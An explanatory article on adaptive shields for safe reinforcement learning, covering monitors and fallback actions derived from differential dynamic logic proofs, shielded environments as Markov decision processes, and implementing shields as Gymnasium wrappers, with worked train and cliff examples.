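# Adaptive shields as environment wrappers in reinforcement learning

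## What a shield is and where it sits between agent and environment

A shield is a safety layer that checks each action a reinforcement learning agent proposes and replaces unsafe ones before they take effect. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot arm, an aircraft or a train. The agent's errors are harmless in a simulator, but on a real railway they can kill people. A shield prevents the unacceptable errors and leaves the agent free to make others.

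Many shields never change their rules. An *adaptive* shield starts with strict rules and relaxes them as measurements reduce uncertainty about the environment. An engineer can treat either kind of shield and the environment behind it as a single unit, called a *shielded environment* or wrapped environment, and connect an agent to it. This makes safety a property of the unit, so nobody has to inspect the agent.

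### The learning loop

At each step the agent observes the current state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The usual mathematical description of this loop is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which has five parts, written (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of possible states and A the set of possible actions.
- P is the transition function. For a state s and an action a, P(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on s and a, whatever happened earlier.
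- R is the reward function. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu et al., 2025) uses a train as its running example. The train must stop before a point e, which the railway's scheduler assigns. The state consists of the train's position x and speed v. Every few moments the agent chooses between accelerating and braking, and P describes the physical effect of that choice. The same command gives a different new speed uphill than downhill. In one experiment, the agent receives a fixed negative reward for every step before the train reaches the station, which encourages speed, and a penalty if the train overshoots.

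The agent's *policy* π assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards from a run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the aim of learning is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return. In the most common setting, the agent has no access to P or R and can only act and observe the next state and reward.

### Why a penalty is not enough

Making the penalty for overshooting very large does not keep the train safe during learning, because an agent without access to R learns about the penalty by incurring it. One overshoot is not enough, since the agent has to find out which combinations of speed and distance lead to one. Learning algorithms also try actions that currently look worse, in case one turns out to be better. This is called *exploration*, and it is not limited to safe actions.

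In experiments by Feng and colleagues, unshielded train agents were penalized for overshooting but still crashed during training. Over 400,000 steps, they crashed about 103 times on average on irregular tracks with precise sensors, and about 94 times on smoother tracks with noisier sensors. The shielded agents did not crash.

Training does not remove the difficulty, because the agent optimises its total reward and the penalty is only one term in that total. Suppose that the train receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for an overshoot, and ignore discounting. Braking late to save three steps then raises the expected return as long as the train overshoots in fewer than three runs out of a hundred. A designer can increase the penalty, but that has drawbacks too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) tested large penalties on an unshielded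 robot in a small grid world, and it never reached the same reward as the shielded robot.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that a hand-written reward may overlook some detail that matters for safety, and that even with a correct reward, agents struggle in situations unlike those they trained on. But they also note that an agent that learns about safety from experience needs no model of its environment, and this approach may be preferable where failures have minor consequences.

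### What a shield does instead

A shield enforces safety separately from the reward. Its *monitor* is a function that takes the current state and the agent's *proposed action* and returns yes or no. The shield passes the proposed action to the environment if the answer is yes and otherwise substitutes a *fallback action* known to be safe. The environment receives only the resulting *executed action*. For the train, the monitor checks whether enough track would remain to stop after one more period of acceleration, and the fallback is to brake at full force.

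The test has to consider future states as well as the current one. A train doing 20 metres per second with ten metres to go has not yet broken the rule against passing e, but no action can stop it in time. A useful monitor must therefore reject the acceleration that would have brought the train there. Krasowski and colleagues give the general condition that an action counts as verified only if every state it may lead to is safe and offers at least one verified action. If the system starts in such a state, the same argument applies at every step, so a safe action is always available. The next section derives such a monitor from a proof.

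The shield enforces safety and leaves the goal to the agent. A train that brakes all day satisfies the monitor, but the agent is still responsible for getting it to the station on time. A good shield is also *permissive*, meaning that it rejects few actions. Ideally, it rejects only those after which safety can no longer be assured.

The price is a model. Somebody has to write down how the environment may behave, and if the real environment behaves otherwise the guarantee lapses. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable, since without some model there is no telling which actions are unsafe in which state. It has also kept shields out of everyday practice. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026)

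A paper on the shield-building tool Tempest attributes the limited use of shields to the formal methods expertise and engineering effort that their models require.

### Before the choice, after it, or inside the policy

A shield placed before the agent's choice gives it a list of permitted actions at every step, and the agent picks from the list. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding, and Krasowski and colleagues call it action masking. The agent's algorithm has to be able to accept such a list. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that several popular algorithms have masked versions that can, and that integration can be hard for an algorithm without one. The learning rule also changes. Q-learning, for instance, estimates an action's value using the best action available in the next state, and under a mask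 it must consider only the permitted actions there.

The shield has to compute the whole set of permitted actions. This is trivial with two actions but can be awkward with a continuous throttle. For example, the masking scheme that Krasowski and colleagues propose for continuous actions requires the full range of actions and the permitted range to have the same centre. Close to the stopping point, a train's permitted commands run from full braking up to some modest limit, so the centre shifts. Trimming both ends equally would keep the centres the same, but it would remove the hardest braking just when the train needs it.

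A shield placed after the agent's choice checks only the action the agent proposes, so it requires almost nothing of the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues call this post-posed shielding and point out that it works even if the agent has no information about the shield, or has stopped learning and follows a fixed policy. They tested it on the Atari game Seaquest, in which the agent steers a submarine using only the screen images. They treated the agent as a black box, while the shield took the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. Both of their rules about surfacing held throughout, and the agent's performance did not change.

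Shield designs differ in what they substitute for a rejected action. Some use a fixed fallback, some a random permitted action, and some the permitted action closest to the proposal, which is called projection. If the agent can rank its options, the shield can use the highest-ranked one that is permitted. Control engineers call similar devices *safety filters*. With all these substitutions, the agent receives a reward for an action it did not choose, and a later section covers how this affects learning.

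The safety layer can also go inside the policy, as the last stage of the neural network that computes the action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares this with treating the same correction as part of the environment. With the correction inside the policy, the learning algorithm can calculate how a change in the network alters the corrected action, but the correction has to be differentiable and the engineer needs access to the network. Treating the correction as part of the environment leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. That is a strong reason to apply it after the agent chooses an action if the safety layer has to work with agents not yet built.

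### From fixed to adaptive shields

Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for reactive systems, programs that respond continually to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues then brought them to reinforcement learning. They compute a shield by solving a game in which the environment makes the worst move the model allows, and the shield permits only actions from which the agent can still win. Fulton and Platzer independently arrived at a related design in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). They derive a monitor from a computer-checked proof about continuous motion, and the agent chooses among the actions the monitor permits.

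These shields are fixed, meaning their model stays the same however much the agent observes. This is a drawback when the designer is unsure about the environment. Feng and colleagues consider a train on hilly track whose slope nobody has mapped. Gravity adds f(x) to the train's acceleration at position x, and the designer knows only an upper limit F on f(x) that holds everywhere. If the brakes alone slow the train at rate B, then on the steepest possible descent it slows at only B − F. A train at speed v that slows at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop.

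Suppose B is 1 metre per second squared and F is half of that, which corresponds to a descent of about 5 per cent. At 20 metres per second, the train needs 200 metres to stop on level track and 400 metres on the steepest descent. A fixed shield must enforce a stopping distance of 400 metres everywhere. Even if the whole line is flat, the train must start braking at twice the necessary distance, and the shield does not adjust with experience.

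An adaptive shield can use what the train measures. Suppose the train measures f to be at most 0.06 at its current position, and the designer knows that f changes by at most 0.0001 per metre of track. The train is guaranteed to stop within 400 metres, so over that stretch f cannot exceed 0.06 + 0.0001 × 400 = 0.10. The brakes therefore deliver at least 0.90, and the required distance falls to about 222 metres. As the train moves on, the old measurement becomes less informative about the track ahead, so the shield loosens its bound until a new measurement arrives. Real sensors are noisy, so such a bound holds only with high probability, and the designer has to decide how much total risk of error to tolerate.

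On irregular tracks with precise sensors, Feng and colleagues report that the train's average return was 5.8 with the shield's adaptive part switched off, 9.1 with it on, and 10.0 with no shield. Neither shielded version crashed, so most of the return lost with the fixed shield was due to its lack of information about the slope.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addressed the same problem by seeking formal guarantees for cases in which no single model is known at design time. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses it by having the shield re-estimate its model from experience, by default every 1,000 episodes.

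The idea of a wrapper predates adaptive shields. Alshiekh and colleagues observed that a shield and an MDP together make another MDP. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) places the check outside the agent and describes it as "wrapping the environment with a safety check". Feng and colleagues extend this to adaptive shields, whose rules change while the agent is running. They define the shield as an environment wrapper and store the current bounds and the remaining tolerance for error in the state of the new MDP.

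## Deriving the safety check and the fallback action from a proof

The monitor can use school mechanics alone to calculate whether the train may accelerate. A proof shows that making this calculation at every step keeps the train safe for the whole journey. The model used in the proof also yields the two functions the shield runs, the monitor and the fallback.

In one of their experiments, Feng and colleagues set the train's acceleration A and braking rate B to 4 metres per second squared, and the time between decisions T to 1 second. Suppose the track is level, the train is travelling at v = 30 metres per second, and it must stop before e = 1,000 metres.

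Full braking takes v²/(2B) = 900/8 = 112.5 metres, so the train can still stop in time if its position x is at most 887.5 metres. If it first accelerates for one second, it covers vT + AT²/2 = 32 metres and reaches 34 metres per second, then needs another 34²/8 = 144.5 metres to brake. The total is 176.5 metres, so the monitor permits acceleration only up to x = 823.5 metres.

Between 823.5 and 887.5 metres, the train is safe, but it has to brake. A monitor that checked only whether the train could stop from its current position would wrongly let it accelerate. At 850 metres, the train could stop by 962.5 metres. After one more second of acceleration, it would be at 882 metres, moving at 34 metres per second, and would not stop until 1,026.5 metres.

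The restriction can lift as the train slows. Suppose the agent asks to accelerate at 830 metres. The shield brakes instead, and a second later the train is at 858 metres, doing 26 metres per second. Accelerating from there would move the point where it can stop to 998.5 metres, so the monitor now permits it. If the agent accelerates, the train reaches 886 metres doing 30 metres per second, 1.5 metres inside the limit. After that, the monitor rejects every request to accelerate, and the train comes to rest at 998.5 metres.

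### Writing the train as a program

To prove that this works in general, the designer writes down the controller and the physics in *differential dynamic logic*, or dL, a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. It describes a system as a *hybrid program*, using a few kinds of statement:

- x := e gives the variable x the value of e, and x := * gives it any real value.
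- ?Q tests the condition Q. If Q is false, the run aborts.
- α ∪ β runs either α or β, and the program leaves open which.
- α; β runs α and then β, and α* repeats α any number of times, including zero.
- {x′ = f(x) & Q} makes x follow the differential equation x′ = f(x) for any length of time during which Q stays true.

The controller for the train offers two branches:

Ctrl = (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)

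The controller can brake, or it can accelerate if the test succeeds. The test is the 176.5-metre calculation with symbols in place of numbers. The controller is *nondeterministic*, meaning that it lists the available choices without picking one, so the agent can learn which to pick.

The physics is a second program:

Plant = t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}

Position changes at rate v, speed changes at rate a, and t measures elapsed time. The condition t ≤ T ensures that the controller acts again after at most T seconds, and v ≥ 0 prevents the brakes from driving the train backwards.

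The safety claim has the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

Init is the condition that A, B and T are positive and that x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, so the train starts with enough room to stop. Safe is the condition that x ≤ e. The square brackets mean "after every run of". The formula therefore means that if the train starts with enough room to stop, it never passes e, however many control periods go by and whichever branches the controller takes.

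The claim also covers the moments between decisions, because the differential equation may stop at any time up to T. For the same reason, the control periods may vary in length, as *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) notes for a similar model of a water tank. Since A, B, T and e remain symbols, one proof covers every train of this kind.

### What the designer must prove

The loop allows infinitely many runs, so nobody can check them one at a time. The proof instead uses an *invariant*, Inv, a condition that holds at the start and that every round of control and motion preserves. For the train, Inv is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which says that full braking would still stop it in time. The designer must prove three things about it:

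- Inv → Safe. A state that satisfies the invariant is safe.
- Inv → [Ctrl; Plant] Inv. A round that starts with the invariant true also ends with it true.
- Inv → ⟨Ctrl⟩ true. Whenever the invariant holds, at least one run of the controller passes all its tests. The angle brackets mean "after some run of".

An adaptive shield adds conditions for bounds that change at run time, which a later section covers.

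The train's invariant implies safety because v²/(2B) is never negative, so x cannot exceed e.

To see that the invariant is preserved, consider D = x + v²/(2B), the point where the train would stop if it braked fully from now on. D changes at the rate v + va/B. Under full braking, a = −B, so the rate is zero and D stays constant. Under acceleration, the rate is v(1 + A/B), which is never negative, so D is largest at the end of the period. If the period lasts the full T seconds, D then equals the left-hand side of the controller's test, which the controller has already found to be at most e.

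A permitted action always exists because the braking branch contains no test that could fail.

A proof assistant such as KeYmaera X checks arguments like these step by step. Feng and colleagues note that an algorithm can decide all the proof obligations if the model contains no unknown functions and its differential equations have polynomial solutions, as they do here. Other models may need a person to guide the proof. On hilly track, for example, the slope is an unknown function of position, so nobody can write down the train's exact motion. Their proof for that case uses rates of change, as the argument about D does, instead of solving the equations.

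### When no safe action exists

The shield can override the agent only if it has another action to execute. The safety formula does not guarantee that one exists, so the third obligation requires it. A failed test aborts the run, and the square brackets in the formula cover only runs that finish. A controller that consists only of the test ?false has no finished runs, so any claim about all of its finished runs is vacuously true. Deleting the braking branch from the train's controller would leave the safety formula provable, but at 850 metres the monitor would reject acceleration and the shield would have no action to replace it with.

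Fulton and Platzer's learning algorithm has a similar gap. Their program assumes that at least one action is always permitted. Their formal analysis also handles the case where no action is permitted, by ending the learning process. The ended process cannot break any rule, even though a real train would still be moving.

The gap can also come from a change that the model leaves out. Suppose the scheduler moves the stopping point e from 1,000 metres to 900 when the train is at 850 metres and travelling at 30 metres per second. Even under full braking, the train will stop at 962.5 metres. The model excludes this case because it treats e as fixed. To allow for such changes, the designer would have to include the scheduler in the model and forbid it to move e closer than the train can stop.

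Reasonable rules can also conflict. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) built a shield for a robot that navigates among obstacles using a laser distance sensor. With only the rules against collisions, the shielded robot tended to move back and forth until time ran out, so they added a rule against repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. Because the actions are continuous, they divided the action space into a grid and counted two actions in the same cell as the same action.

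With a coarse grid and a long memory, this rule can forbid every action the collision rules allow. With a grid size of 3 and a memory of 100 steps, the robot ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With a grid size of 30 and the same memory, this happened in none of the 500 episodes, but a logical check carried out before deployment showed that this configuration also had states with no permitted action.

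Kim and colleagues call a shield a *proper shield* if it can supply a safe action in every state. They call the underlying property of the rules *realizability*, meaning that some action satisfies all the rules whatever the robot observes and whatever the shield has stored. For the train, a safe action has to exist only in states that satisfy its invariant. Nothing can stop the train in time at 890 metres and 30 metres per second, but the shield never lets it reach that state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a general result of this kind. If a shield is non-blocking, meaning that following it never leads to a state without a permitted action, then an agent that has complied so far can keep complying whatever the environment does.

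### Reading the monitor off the controller

In this framework, an action records how to resolve each choice the controller leaves open. For the train, it specifies which branch to take. The monitor follows the controller along the recorded choices and evaluates each test it reaches, taking earlier assignments into account. It returns yes if all the tests succeed. A request to brake passes immediately, while a request to accelerate passes only if one inequality holds. The monitor need not simulate the train's motion because the proof already covers it.

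Feng and colleagues prove that this procedure gives a computable monitor for any controller that contains no loops, differential equations, quantifiers, modalities such as the square brackets, or unknown functions. The physics part of the model can contain differential equations and unknown functions because the monitor never runs it.

They also give a version of the train with a continuous throttle, where the agent commands an acceleration u between −B and A. If the train responds exactly as commanded, the monitor checks that u is in this range and that

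x + vT + uT²/2 + (v + uT)²/(2B) ≤ e

At 850 metres and 30 metres per second, this permits any u up to about 0.92, including coasting, while the two-action controller permits only braking. A monitor can therefore become more permissive with the same invariant if the controller offers finer choices.

However, this formula has a flaw at very low speed. Suppose the train is 5 centimetres before the stopping point, moving at 0.5 metres per second, and the agent commands gentle braking at u = −1. The left-hand side is about 999.98, so the monitor accepts the action. The train then rolls 12.5 centimetres and stops 7.5 centimetres too far. The error arises because the formula applies the deceleration for a full second, which would have the train rolling backwards for the second half of it, and the condition v ≥ 0 forbids that.

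An attempt to prove that the controller preserves the invariant would fail on this case. A designer could repair the controller by adding a separate test, x + v²/(2|u|) ≤ e, for braking commands that stop the train within the period. The trains in Feng and colleagues' experiments have only two actions and do not have this problem.

### Finding the fallback action

The designer can usually specify the fallback by hand, such as full braking for the train. Feng and colleagues argue that this takes little extra work, because proving that a permitted action always exists means describing one. If the proof is constructive, meaning it shows existence by producing an example, a program can extract the fallback from it.

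A solver can also find a fallback automatically. The method replaces each open choice in the controller with a variable and turns the statement "some run passes all the tests" into an arithmetic condition on those variables. For the train, let c = 0 stand for braking and c = 1 for acceleration. At 850 metres and 30 metres per second, the condition is

c = 0, or (c = 1 and 1,026.5 ≤ 1,000)

The only solution is c = 0, so the shield brakes. With a continuous throttle, the solver would search for a suitable value of u in the same way. This works for every controller that meets the conditions for a monitor, provided the invariant holds. However, the solver has to run inside the control loop, which adds a delay. Tools such as ModelPlex avoid this delay by requiring the designer to supply a fallback.

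The choice among safe actions can greatly affect the agent's performance. Kim and colleagues compared a shield that returned any safe action with one that kept the robot's turn as close as possible to the one proposed. The second shield raised the success rate from 47 to 69 per cent for a robot whose controller received no laser data, but hardly changed it for two well-trained controllers. They list the time it takes to compute a safe replacement as an open problem.

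### Checking the model while the system runs

Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method derives monitors inside KeYmaera X and produces a proof of correctness for each. Some of the steps that simplify a monitor can make it reject actions that the model's controller allows, but it still rejects every action that the model forbids.

ModelPlex can also produce a *model monitor*, which checks whether the model's physics can account for the change in state over a step. Suppose the train is travelling at 30 metres per second and the model predicts that one second of braking will slow it to 26. If it slows only to 27, its brakes are weaker than the model assumes, and the safety proof no longer applies. Sensors are never exact, so a practical model has to include some tolerance.

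When a check fails, ModelPlex starts a fail-safe action. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that this action keeps the system safe only if there is a limit on how far the real system departs from the model; otherwise, the action is a best effort.

In Fulton and Platzer's method, *Justified Speculative Control*, the agent chooses among the permitted actions while the model monitor succeeds. When the monitor fails, the agent may choose any action, because a proof about a wrong model is not a good reason to restrict it.

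They tested this on simulated cruise control, where a car must follow another without hitting or losing it. After 1,000 training steps in an environment that matched the model, the shielded agent's policy didn't crash from any of 12,848 starting states, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,644. The shielded policy lost the lead car from 12,559 of those states, so it had hardly learned to follow the car ahead.

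They then shifted the car's position by two units with 5 per cent probability, which the model did not allow for. Depending on the length of training, the shielded agent's policies crashed from three to seven starting states, while ordinary Q-learning's still crashed from more than 10,000. This is encouraging, but the disturbance was occasional and the model was otherwise accurate. A train with weakened brakes, by contrast, stays outside its model. Braking at once is still the most sensible response, so ModelPlex's approach suits it better.

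The software that runs on a machine may also differ from the verified formula. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by generating verified executable controllers and monitors from dL models, using three theorem provers, and tests the results on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical model is accurate, which the monitors check as the robot runs.

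### Computing a shield from temporal logic

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shields automatically, so the designer does not have to find an invariant. The designer writes the rules in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "in the next step", and supplies a simplified model with finitely many states. In their example, a 100-litre water tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game between shield and environment has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres may flow in before the valve can close again. The shield always has a safe action, and it rejects no more actions than the simplified model requires. However, the number of states grows quickly as the model becomes more precise. Dividing the train's 1,000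 metres and speeds up to 60 metres per second into steps of one unit gives 60,000 combinations, and steps a tenth as large give 6 million. A different braking rate would require a new computation. The dL monitor evaluates one inequality with exact positions and speeds, for any braking rate, but the designer has to find the invariant and prove it. Temporal logic is therefore easier to use for rules about sequences and timing in a small system, and dL is better suited to continuous motion.

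## Writing the shielded environment as a Markov decision process

Let φ(s, a) be the action the environment receives when the agent proposes a in state s. If the monitor accepts a, φ(s, a) is a itself. Otherwise, it is the fallback action for s. For the train at 850 metres and 30 metres per second, φ maps both "accelerate" and "brake" to "brake".

An agent behind a shield therefore faces an environment that responds to a as the original environment would respond to φ(s, a). This environment is also a Markov decision process. If P(s′ | s, a) is the original probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the new transition function is

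P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

The agent observes the same states as before and can propose the same actions, but the override is now part of how the environment behaves. In the new process, proposing to accelerate at 850 metres slows the train down.

### An agent near a cliff

The next example is smaller than the train example, so we can list every transition. An agent stands in one of three cells in a row, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with a cliff beyond cell 2. The action "stay" leaves the agent where it is. The action "right" moves it one cell with probability 0.9 and two cells with probability 0.1. The monitor rejects "right" in cells 1 and 2, and the fallback is "stay".

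| Cell | Proposed action | Next state without shield | Executed action | Next state with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay | 0 | stay | 0 |
| 0 | right | 1 (0.9) or 2 (0.1) | right | 1 (0.9) or 2 (0.1) |
| 1 | stay | 1 | stay | 1 |
| 1 | right | 2 (0.9) or cliff (0.1) | stay | 1 |
| 2 | stay | 2 | stay | 2 |
| 2 | right | cliff | stay | 2 |

In the wrapped process, the agent can never go over the cliff. It starts in cell 0, 1 or 2. The last column lists every state it can reach from these cells in one step, and each is also cell 0, 1 or 2. By induction, the agent is in one of these cells at every step.

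This argument depends only on the starting cell and the last column of the table. It holds however the agent chooses its proposals, even if the agent acts at random or tries to reach the cliff. Without the shield, an agent that starts in cell 0 and always proposes "right" goes over the cliff within three steps.

The guarantee prevents an agent in cell 1 from ever reaching cell 2, even though the move would succeed nine times out of ten. The only way into cell 2 is a double step from cell 0.

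### Filtering, replacing and removing actions

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the wrapped process in the same way and calls it a *filtered MDP*. The definition starts from a set of failure states, such as the cliff, which the agent must never enter. A set of states is *controlled-invariant* if some policy can keep the system inside it forever, and Ω* is the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failure states. An action is safe in a state of Ω* if every state it may lead to is also in Ω*. A *perfect safety filter* φ replaces unsafe actions with safe ones and leaves safe actions unchanged.

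The filtered MDP has state set Ω*, the original actions and discount factor, and the transition function P_φ. Its reward function is r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)), so the reward depends on the executed action.

In the cell example, Ω* consists of cells 0, 1 and 2. Both actions are safe in cell 0, and only "stay" is safe in cells 1 and 2, so the monitor and fallback above form a perfect filter. For the train on level track, Ω* is the set of states that satisfy the invariant, since no action stops the train sooner than full braking.

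The safety proof does not require the largest set. A monitor that also rejected "right" in cell 0 would keep the agent just as safe, but an agent that started there could never move. Oh and colleagues use the largest set to prove a result about optimal performance, which a later section covers.

The starting state matters because, as Oh and colleagues prove, no policy that depends only on the current state can avoid failure with certainty from a state outside Ω*. Their definition of safety requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero. Many other methods use a *constrained MDP*, which limits the expected cost of failures instead. With a limit of 0.1 expected falls per run, an agent that starts in cell 1 could step right once in every run.

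In practice, the guarantee depends on the quality of the filter. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks, one of which was to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing a wall. One of their filters simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and accepted the action if the car could stop safely within a fixed number of steps. With this filter, the car broke no safety rule in either task across five training runs. Another filter used a neural network to estimate whether the current state was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than the two unfiltered methods in the comparison. Both filters sat in the same place between agent and environment, but the second did not always supply a safe action because its neural network made errors.

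For shields that choose the replacement at random, Krasowski and colleagues define a replacement policy π_r, where π_r(ã | s) is the probability of executing the permitted action ã after a rejection in state s. The transition probabilities for a rejected action are then an average over the possible replacements:

P_r(s′ | s) = Σ π_r(ã | s) P(s′ | s, ã)

The reward for a rejected action is an average of the same kind. Suppose the agent in the cell example can also move one cell left, and the shield replaces a rejected action with "stay" or "left" with equal probability. A request to go right in cell 2 then leads to cell 2 or cell 1, with probability 0.5 each. Both cells are safe, so the induction still works.

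In this formula, the replacement does not depend on the agent's proposed action. The function φ(s, a) covers projection, where the replacement depends on that action.

Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the replacement probabilities must not change over time. If the shield began to choose "left" more often as training went on, no single transition function would describe the process. The agent would still be safe, but convergence proofs for learning algorithms usually assume a fixed MDP.

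For preemptive shields, which act before the agent's choice, Alshiekh and colleagues remove the unsafe actions from the MDP instead of redirecting them. In the cell example, the action "right" would not exist in cells 1 and 2. The agent could still reach the same states as in the wrapped process.

Their construction also pairs each state of the environment with a state of the shield, which is necessary if the shield has memory. In their water tank example, the shield follows a three-second rule, so its response to a request to close the valve depends on how long the valve has been open as well as on the water level. If the state contained only the level and the valve's position, the same request in the same state would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Adding the time since the last switch makes the process an MDP again.

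The monitors for the cells and the train on level track use only the current state, so they do not need this addition. An adaptive shield does, because its bounds change as it runs. A later section defines the larger state.

### Matching the environment to the shield's model

In the cell example, the shield and the environment use the same states and actions. A real train, or a detailed simulator, has many more variables than the shield's model. Feng and colleagues therefore define a *compatible environment*, which includes three maps between the environment and the model:

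- The state map turns each environment state into a model state. For the train, it picks out the position and speed from a state that may also include the brake temperature and the number of passengers.
- The action map turns each environment action into a model action. Every model action must correspond to at least one environment action.
- The reverse action map selects one of those environment actions for each model action. The shield uses it to execute a fallback such as "brake".

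The definition also assigns values to the model's constants and unknowns, such as the braking rate and the true slope of the track. It includes conditions on measurements, but only an adaptive shield needs them.

The main condition is that the model must allow every transition that can occur when the environment is in a state that satisfies the invariant and the action is one the monitor permits there. The condition does not cover rejected actions or states that violate the invariant, so the designer need not model what happens after a train overshoots.

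The model also does not need the correct probabilities. A model in which "right" moves the agent one or two cells is compatible with the cell example, even if the designer does not know how often the double step occurs. A model that allowed only single steps would not be compatible. Its monitor would accept "right" in cell 1, and the agent would go over the cliff one time in ten. A model that allowed steps of up to three cells would be compatible but too restrictive, because its monitor would reject "right" even in cell 0.

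A poor action map can also break compatibility. Suppose the train's brake lever has a half-strength position, which the action map treats as the model's "brake". The monitor accepts every request to brake, because the proof assumes braking at the full rate B. With the numbers from the previous section, a train at 887.5 metres, travelling at 30 metres per second, would need 225 metres to stop at half strength and would come to rest at 1,112.5 metres instead of 1,000. The designer has to give half-strength braking its own test in the model or remove it from the agent's options.

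If the environment is compatible, the induction for the cells extends to any fixed shield that has the proof described in the previous section. Suppose the current state satisfies the invariant. The shield executes the proposed action if the monitor accepts it and the fallback otherwise, and in either case the executed action passes the controller's tests. Because the environment is compatible, the model can reach the next state in a single round of control and motion. The designer has proved that every such round preserves the invariant, so the next state also satisfies it. The invariant implies safety, so the system is safe at every step.

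Alshiekh and colleagues had earlier set a similar requirement. The simplified model behind their shield, which they call an *abstraction*, must allow every sequence of events the environment can produce. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the shield enters a "paradise state" and permits every action. This simplifies the computation, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the abstraction. On a real machine, however, unexpected behaviour is a reason for more caution, so a fail-safe action like ModelPlex's would be better.

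In some environments, no realistic model gives the agent a safe action in every situation. For example, a parked car cannot prevent another driver from hitting it. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for a weaker requirement, such as *legal safety*, which does not count unavoidable violations that others cause.

### Rewarding the proposed or the executed action

When the shield overrides the agent, the reward could depend on either the proposed or the executed action. Oh and colleagues use the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues also use it in all the training methods they compare, although some of those methods subtract a penalty for the override. Feng and colleagues define the reward as R(s, a, s′), where a is the proposed action.

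This choice can change what the agent learns. Suppose the agent in the cell example can also choose "work", which leaves it in place and which the monitor always permits. "Right" earns a reward of 1, "work" earns 0.5 and "stay" earns nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent is in cell 1, where the shield replaces "right" with "stay".

If the reward depends on the executed action, the agent gets no reward for proposing "right". The best policy is then to work at every step, which gives a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

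If the reward depends on the proposed action, proposing "right" earns 1 at every step, for a return of 10. The best policy is now to propose "right" at every step, so the agent collects a reward the designer intended for movement while the shield keeps it in place.

The opposite error is also possible. If the reward function penalizes the energy used in accelerating, then when the agent requests acceleration and the shield rejects it, the agent would be penalized for energy the train never used.

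Neither choice affects safety, because the induction uses only the transitions. The definition by Feng and colleagues may just be loose notation, since their algorithm stores the fallback under the same name as the action it replaces. In their train experiment, the reward depends on the train's progress and not directly on the action, so both versions give the same result. For rewards that depend directly on the action, the executed action is the better choice.

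Even then, a trained agent may keep proposing unsafe actions. In the original cell example, "right" and "stay" have the same effect in cell 1 of the wrapped process, so the agent has no reason to prefer "stay". Alshiekh and colleagues also consider penalizing rejected actions, but note that this does not guarantee the final policy will avoid them. With either approach, the shield has to stay in place after training.

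### The wrapper as software

Many reinforcement learning programs use an interface called Gymnasium. An environment in this interface has a function `reset`, which starts a new run, and a function `step`, which takes an action and returns the next state and the reward. A wrapper provides the same two functions and calls those of the environment inside it. In simplified form, the wrapper for a fixed shield looks like this:

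```
function reset():
    s = env.reset()
    require invariant(model_state(s))
    return s

function step(proposed):
    m = model_state(s)
    if monitor(m, model_action(proposed)):
        executed = proposed
    else:
        executed = env_action(fallback(m))
    s, reward, done = env.step(executed)
    return s, reward, done, executed
```

The functions `model_state`, `model_action` and `env_action` are the three maps from the definition of a compatible environment. The check in `reset` ensures that each run starts in a state that satisfies the invariant. The environment calculates the reward from the action it receives, so the reward is for the executed action. The wrapper also returns that action, in case the learning algorithm needs it.

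Programmers often use several wrappers at once, and their order matters. One common type repeats each action for several steps. If such a wrapper sits between the shield and the environment and performs every action twice, the shield accepts "right" in cell 0, but the agent moves twice and goes over the cliff with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. If the repeating wrapper sits between the agent and the shield instead, the shield checks each move and the agent stays safe. A wrapper that calculates rewards from actions, however, belongs between the shield and the environment, where it receives the executed action.

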